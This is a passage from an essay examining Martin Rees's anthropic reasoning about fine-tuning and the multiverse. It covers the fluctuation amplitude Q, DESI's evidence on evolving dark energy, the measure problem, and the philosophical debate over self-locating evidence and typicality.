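Sorini and his co-authors' suggestion that other constants vary might not help. Rees considers Q, the size of the initial unevenness in the distribution of matter, which is about 10⁻⁵ in our universe. If Q were below about 10⁻⁶, gas would not easily cool and form stars, and any small galaxies might lose their heavy elements. Above about 10⁻³, huge clouds of matter would collapse early, mostly into black holes. A universe with Q at 10⁻⁴ looks quite promising. Rees thinks its astronomers might find their surroundings more interesting than ours, with galaxies as massive as our large clusters. Livio and Rees add that passing stars might disrupt planetary systems more often there.

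A larger Q also allows a larger Λ. Until Λ dominates the expansion, the unevenness of matter grows in proportion to the size of the universe. If Q is 10⁻⁴ rather than 10⁻⁵, galaxies form when the universe is a tenth of the size and matter is 10³ times denser. The limit on Λ is therefore proportional to Q³.

If the two values of Q are equally common and the prior for Λ is flat, then for every universe with our Q in which galaxies can form, there are about a thousand with the larger Q, and most of those have a much larger Λ than ours. Our universe would be typical only if large values of Q were about a thousand times rarer than ours among all universes. This factor would be smaller if high-Q universes had fewer stable planetary systems. Rees acknowledges that if high-Q universes were more probable, we should be surprised not to live in one and would have to look for a theory that strongly favors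 low Q.

Such a theory may exist, because Q probably depends on the details of inflation, but we have no independent evidence of what those details are. The effect of Q also depends on other constants. With a hundred times more dark matter relative to ordinary matter, for example, dwarf galaxies could form even at Q = 10⁻⁸. Each constant that varies needs its own prior, and these priors may not be independent.

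### Dark energy that changes with time

All these calculations assume that dark energy is a cosmological constant, and Rees gives his percentiles only on that assumption. Results from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) have cast doubt on it. Sound waves in the early universe left galaxies slightly more likely to be a certain distance apart, and DESI uses that distance as a ruler to measure how the universe has expanded.

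In 2025 the DESI team combined three years of its data with the microwave background and with each of three supernova catalogues. The data favored changing dark energy at 2.8, 3.8 or 4.2σ, depending on the catalogue (Camilleri, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Supernovae Unite*). A 3σ result would occur by chance about one time in 400, and physicists usually want 5σ before they claim a discovery. Later corrections to the catalogues brought the three results to between 3.2σ and 3.4σ. Camilleri and colleagues then merged two of the catalogues into a sample of 2,884 supernovae and found a 3.3σ preference for changing dark energy, but a Bayesian comparison favored it only weakly.

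Other checks give similar results. *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (2026), from the Dark Energy Survey, reports a preference of 3.0σ, and between 2.3σ and 3.2σ when the team leaves out one measurement at a time. In *Stable cosmology under flexible covariances*, Kolonia, Li and colleagues (2026) allowed for possible errors in the surveys' uncertainty estimates, and the preference fell only slightly, from 3.15σ to 3.07σ.

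A bias in the measurements is harder to exclude. *Evolving dark energy after DESI* (2026) reports that leaving out nearby supernovae substantially weakened the preference for evolving dark energy in DESI's first-year analysis. According to *A precise test of the ΛCDM cosmology with baryon acoustic oscillations* (2026), DESI and microwave background data without any supernovae show that preference at only about 2σ to 3σ.

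Cosmologists disagree about the DESI result. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, quotes Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, as "very convinced" by it. George Efstathiou of Cambridge is even more confident that the team's interpretation is wrong. DESI has finished its planned five-year survey, mapping more than 47 million galaxies and quasars, and Berkeley Lab (2026) expects the first dark energy results from the full data in 2027.

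A changing dark energy might not alter the percentages above much. In Camilleri and colleagues' best fit, its density was a little over half of today's when the universe was a quarter of its present size, peaked about 5% above today's a few billion years ago, and has fallen since. Such dark energy would have interfered with early galaxies even less than a constant Λ, which would make our universe less typical, perhaps by a factor of two.

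The prior would be a bigger difficulty. If dark energy comes from a field that is slowly losing energy, the prior must cover how common each possible slope of the field's potential and each starting point is, as well as each energy. The slope would have to be extremely gentle, or the field would have reached the bottom long ago. Galaxies would form just as well if the energy stayed constant, so anthropic selection could not easily explain why it is changing.

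### The measure problem

Even a theory that gave the physics of every possible universe would leave the problem of how to count them. Eternal inflation produces infinitely many universes of every kind it allows, so we cannot find the proportion of each kind by division. Similarly, the proportion of whole numbers that are even depends on the order in which we list them. In the usual order half are even, but if we list them as 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4 and so on, only a third are, even though the list still includes every number. A rule for counting in an infinite multiverse is called a measure, and different measures give different probabilities. Stoeger and colleagues think that we cannot assign probabilities at all if the collection of real universes is infinite.

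Rees says little about this. He writes that he will "skate over" the question of how to handle infinities, and refers readers to a 2006 paper he co-authored, which he calls "a brave attempt" at it.

The age of our universe is strong evidence against an obvious measure, which counts everything that has happened up to some time and then lets that time increase. Inflating space grows so fast that the newest universes always vastly outnumber older ones. Under this measure, almost all observers would therefore live in universes barely old enough to contain them, and ours is much older than that.

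The problem of Boltzmann brains also returns if Λ is constant. Our universe will then expand faster and faster until it is almost empty, but Janssen explains that such empty space still has a tiny temperature. Given enough time, random fluctuations in it will produce anything, including brains with false memories. Ordinary observers live only near the beginning, while the brains keep appearing forever, so on the most straightforward count we should expect to be such brains. Rees's argument against Boltzmann therefore also counts against the multiverse, and against any single universe whose Λ lasts forever. Dark energy that faded away could avoid this problem in our own universe, but not in others where Λ stayed constant.

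Physicists have devised measures that avoid these absurd results, for instance by counting only events within the region that a single observer could affect or see. Janssen still described the measure problem as unsolved in June 2026. Rejecting the measures that give absurd results leaves more than one, and the choice among them directly affects Rees's test. When Barnes and colleagues applied different measures to their simulated universes, whether the multiverse successfully predicted our universe's value of Λ depended crucially on the measure.

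## Whether fine-tuning is itself evidence for other universes

We may wait decades for a tested theory that predicts other big bangs, or for a reliable prior for the constants. But we already have evidence of fine-tuning, and some people think that is reason enough to accept other universes. Grover (1998) argues in *Cosmological Fecundity* that fine-tuning should lead us to accept, at least provisionally, that there are many universes of different kinds, because the existence of ours then becomes less surprising.

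This conflates the claim that a multiverse, if we had other grounds for believing in it, would explain why there is a universe suited to life with the claim that our universe's suitability for life is a reason to believe in a multiverse. The astronomer Arthur Eddington's story about a fishing net shows how the first kind of claim can be true without the second. A net with two-inch holes never brings up a fish shorter than two inches. If we already know that the sea is full of small fish, the net explains why none are in the catch, but the catch gives us no reason to think that small fish exist.

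### Laws and by-laws

Rees mostly makes a weaker claim than that fine-tuning is evidence for other universes. In Carr's volume he writes that the apparent tuning would not be surprising if our universe belonged to a multiverse, and he leaves it to physics to find out whether it does. He lays out the possibilities in a decision tree. If a final theory fixes every constant uniquely, any other big bang would produce the same constants as ours, and anthropic explanations are irrelevant. If the theory lets the constants vary, some of our laws of nature hold only locally, and anthropic explanations of them are unavoidable.

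A theory could also fix some features and leave others open. Rees borrows the physicist Paul Davies's analogy of a snowflake, which has six-fold symmetry because of the shape of water molecules but a particular pattern that depends on the temperature and humidity it passed through as it grew. Livio and Rees cite Johannes Kepler as a warning. He looked for a deep reason why there were six planets, the number known in his time, at their particular distances from the Sun. He nested the five regular solids inside one another, which left room for exactly six planets and gave the right spacings to within 10%. We now know that both the number and the distances are accidents of how the solar system formed.

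Ellis requires the other universes to be real because, if there had been only one big bang, our constants would be a mere accident, even if the laws of physics allow them to vary. He notes that another contributor, James Bjorken, writes about "constructing ensembles" of universes, which we are "regrettably unable" to do. Even if a multiverse were real, Ellis would still ask why it exists rather than a lifeless one.

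Some of Rees's other remarks, such as his refusal to accept our universe's recipe as a brute fact, lean towards the stronger claim that fine-tuning is itself evidence for other universes. Livio and Rees are more careful. They write that perplexity about fine-tuning motivates some physicists to explore multiverse models, but stress, as Carroll does, that nobody developed the models just to explain fine-tuning.

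The philosopher D. H. Mellor thought that Rees treated fine-tuning as a reason to believe in other universes. Replying to a talk that Rees had based on *Before the Beginning*, Mellor agreed that there could be scientific evidence for theories that predict other universes. But he said that making life in our universe less surprising was a spurious reason to believe in them. A fact supports a hypothesis only if the fact is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false, and it isn't obvious that other universes make anything about ours more probable.

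### The firing squad and the dice

In Livio and Rees's version of Leslie's story, a firing squad shoots a dozen bullets at you and every one misses. Your survival is surprising, even though you had to survive to be able to think about it. The story is a good answer to anyone who says that fine-tuning needs no explanation because we could not have observed anything else.

The firing-squad analogy supports the multiverse less than it seems to. If every shooter misses you, the natural explanation is that they meant to, which would have made your survival very likely. If thousands of other prisoners had also faced firing squads that morning, somebody would probably have survived, but your own chances would have been no better.

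Ian Hacking made a similar objection in 1987. A gambler who thinks that a double six is "due" after a long run without one commits the gambler's fallacy. Hacking described its inverse, in which someone walks into a room, sees a double six and concludes that the players have been rolling for a long time. The chance of that roll was 1 in 36 however many rolls came before it. Hacking was objecting to the idea that our universe is one in a long series, each beginning after the last has ended. In 2000 Roger White extended the objection to universes that exist side by side. He argued that because other universes do not make this one any likelier to allow life, the fact that it does is no evidence for them.

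Defenders of the multiverse change the story so that you wait outside, and the players call you in only if someone rolls a double six. The chance that they will call you is 3% if they roll once and 94% if they roll a hundred times, so a call is good evidence that they rolled many times. White answers that we are not like the person outside, because we were not disembodied spirits waiting for some universe to accommodate us.

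Both sides have produced many more analogies of this kind. In *Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence*, Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell (2022) try to avoid relying on them by asking what general rules of reasoning imply.

### What exactly is the evidence?

Suppose that each universe independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of allowing life, and that we are undecided whether there is one universe or a thousand.

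Suppose each universe independently has a 0.1% chance of allowing life, and we start out 50% confident that there are a thousand universes rather than one. If the evidence is that *some* universe allows life, it strongly favors the multiverse. The probability that at least one of a thousand universes allows life is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, against 0.1% for a single universe. The evidence is therefore about 632 times as likely under the multiverse, and our confidence in it should rise from 50% to 99.8%. If the evidence is that *this* universe allows life, its probability is 0.1% on both hypotheses, and our confidence should stay at 50%.

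White prefers the statement that this universe permits life to the weaker statement that some universe does, because it implies the weaker one and tells us more, and we should use everything we know. The weaker statement has another problem. Bostrom (2002) points out in *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds* that if a universe is big enough, every possible human observation is made somewhere in it. If our evidence were only ever that somebody observes something, no observation could count against a theory that the universe is that big. Defending Rees with the weaker statement would therefore make his test for over-tuning useless.

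But the second statement also has a problem, because it treats our universe as one we had picked out in advance and then checked for life, as we might check a planet. Nobody could have picked it out if it had been lifeless. Each of us instead knows "I am in a universe that allows life". Philosophers call this self-locating evidence because it is partly about the person's own location.

Two well-known rules are used to weigh such evidence. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of the set of all observers, usually after ruling out every possibility in which there are no observers. In the example, this favors the thousand universes by 632 to 1, just as the first statement did. Under the self-indication assumption, you favor hypotheses in proportion to how many observers they imply. A thousand universes contain on average a thousand times as many observers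 as one, so this rule favors them by 1,000 to 1.

Isaacs and his co-authors find that the leading approaches agree that fine-tuned life in our own universe confirms a multiverse. In their 2021 draft, they specify that the approaches agree "at least in a suitably idealized setting". They also prove two theorems showing that any rule for updating beliefs that meets a few reasonable conditions will give this result. This is a strong reply to White because it doesn't depend on finding the right dice analogy.

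However, the two rules give the same result for different reasons. Suppose every universe were certain to allow life, so there was no fine-tuning. The self-sampling assumption would then favor neither hypothesis, but the self-indication assumption would still favor the thousand universes by 1,000 to 1, because they would contain a thousand times as many observers. Under the self-indication assumption, our existence is evidence for a multiverse, and fine-tuning does not strengthen that evidence.

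Many people also find the self-indication assumption impossible to believe. In *Probabilistic inference in very large universes*, Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2026) reject it because a theorist could make any hypothesis probable by adding a huge number of observers to it. They count observers when working out what a single theory predicts, but not when deciding how plausible the theory was to begin with.

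We have always known that we exist, so if our starting probabilities already include that knowledge, our existence can't raise them again. But physicists discovered in the twentieth century that life seems to need special constants, and the philosopher Simon Friederich builds an argument on this discovery in *Multiverse Theories* (2021). Suppose we first think nearly every universe would allow life and then learn that only 1 in 1,000 would. The probability of life existing anywhere falls from nearly 100% to 0.1% if there is one universe, but only to 63% if there are a thousand. The discovery therefore counts much more heavily against a single universe. White could still object that we know life exists in this universe, not just that it exists somewhere.

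All of this assumes that there is a meaningful probability of a universe allowing life. Isaacs and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is controversial, but they follow physicists in making it and don't defend it. Timothy McGrew, Lydia McGrew and Eric Vestrup argued in 2001 that the probabilities may not exist. If a constant could take any value from zero to infinity and all were equally likely, every finite range would have a probability of zero, and the probabilities could not add up to 1.

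White's objection therefore isn't decisive, since "this universe allows life" is not the best description of what we know. But the replies don't give Rees a usable number, because the 1 in 1,000 in the example is made up and the real figure depends on the same unknown prior that is a problem for his test for over-tuning.

### Whether we should assume that we are typical

The self-sampling assumption is a version of typicality, which Rees's test for over-tuning also needs. In 2007 the physicists James Hartle and Mark Srednicki argued that we have no right to assume that we are typical. They imagined a theory in which intelligent beings live in Jupiter's atmosphere and far outnumber us. They said it would be absurd to reject such a theory just because it makes humans untypical. They also accused their opponents of a "selection fallacy", reasoning as though some physical process had picked us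 at random. This is close to White's remark about disembodied spirits.

Hartle and Srednicki concluded that we can infer from our data only that they occur in at least one region of the universe. On this view, two theories that both guarantee such a region fit our data equally well, even if the data are common under one theory and extremely rare under the other.

Don Page had already explained in Carr's volume why typicality needs no random process. He supposes that every observation to which a theory gives some weight occurs. To test the theory, we treat our observation *as if* someone had drawn it at random using those weights. Replying to Hartle and Srednicki in 2007, Page added that a complete observation should single out one of the alternatives to which a theory assigns probabilities. "Our data exist somewhere" fails this requirement because many different sets of data can all exist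 in a big universe.

Azhar and colleagues make the same complaint with a textbook problem. One urn holds 2 white balls and 8 black, and another holds 8 white and 2 black. You choose an urn at random and draw a white ball. The probability that you chose the first urn is now 1/5. But if you use only the fact that your urn contains at least one white ball, the probability stays at 1/2, because both urns do. Nobody reasons like this in a laboratory, and physicists who did could never estimate a particle's decay rate.

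Azhar and colleagues answer the charge of a selection fallacy with a thought experiment. Five clones wake in identical rooms, numbered in the order the clones were created. The experimenters also randomly assign each clone a second number from 1 to 5. The rooms were not assigned at random, but if all five clones bet that their room is number 5, exactly one wins, just as when they all bet that their random number is 5. Azhar and colleagues see no relevant difference between the two bets.

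They agree that the conclusion about Jupiter would be absurd, but they assume only that we are typical of observers who share all our beliefs about ourselves and our surroundings. Someone who knows she is human does not share all her beliefs with a creature on Jupiter. Livio and Rees make a similar point with an example they credit to Susskind. If you wake up and wonder what you are, you shouldn't conclude that you are an insect, even though there are about 10¹⁹ insects, because insects don't wonder what they are.

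The most thorough recent challenge comes from the philosopher Emily Adlam, in *Against Self-Location* (2024). Adlam separates two kinds of uncertainty about where we are. *Questioning Self-Location*, a short version written for the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, gives the example of waking up and wondering what time it is. You wake at only one time, so you are unsure which of several possible histories is true. By contrast, clones in an experiment could know every fact about it and still not know which clone they were. Adlam calls this *pure* self-locating uncertainty and argues that no rule for assigning probabilities to it is rationally compelling. Uncertainty about which universe of a multiverse we are in is of this kind.

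On Adlam's view, the bets show which policy produces the most winners, and a clone who cares about that should follow it, but they do not show what any one clone ought to believe. This is a fair criticism, but if we may assume that we are as untypical as we like, almost any theory of a big enough universe can be reconciled with almost any observation. Physicists who want to test such theories therefore have good reason to assume typicality, even if nobody can prove that they must.

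### What Rees keeps if the skeptics are right

If White is right, fine-tuning gives us no reason to prefer a multiverse to coincidence. Rees could still say that a multiverse would explain why observers exist somewhere, though not why this particular universe has them. White's objection would not affect Rees's argument from a theory confirmed in our own universe, because that argument does not use fine-tuning as evidence.

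Fine-tuning could also still suggest where to look for an explanation. Butterfield's *The Multiverse* (2025), a philosophical study of three multiverse proposals, describes how this happened with inflation. For space to be as flat as it is today, the density of the universe one second after the big bang had to match a critical value to about one part in 10¹⁶. Inflation explains this by driving the density towards that value almost regardless of where it started. Cosmologists now give more weight to inflation's correct predictions about the slight unevenness of the microwave background. White would not object to the original reasoning from flatness either, because inflation makes it likelier that *this* universe is flat. Butterfield distinguishes such explanations, which show that a value is typical, from anthropic ones, which show only that observers are likely to see it.

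Rees would lose more if Hartle, Srednicki and Adlam were right, because he could no longer use the test for over-tuning and might also lose part of the argument from a confirmed theory. He gave the example of a theory that explains why there are three kinds of neutrinos. If the theory predicted three in every universe, finding three here would support it whether or not we are typical. If the number varied between universes, finding three would count for or against the theory only if we also assumed something about which universe we are likely to be in.
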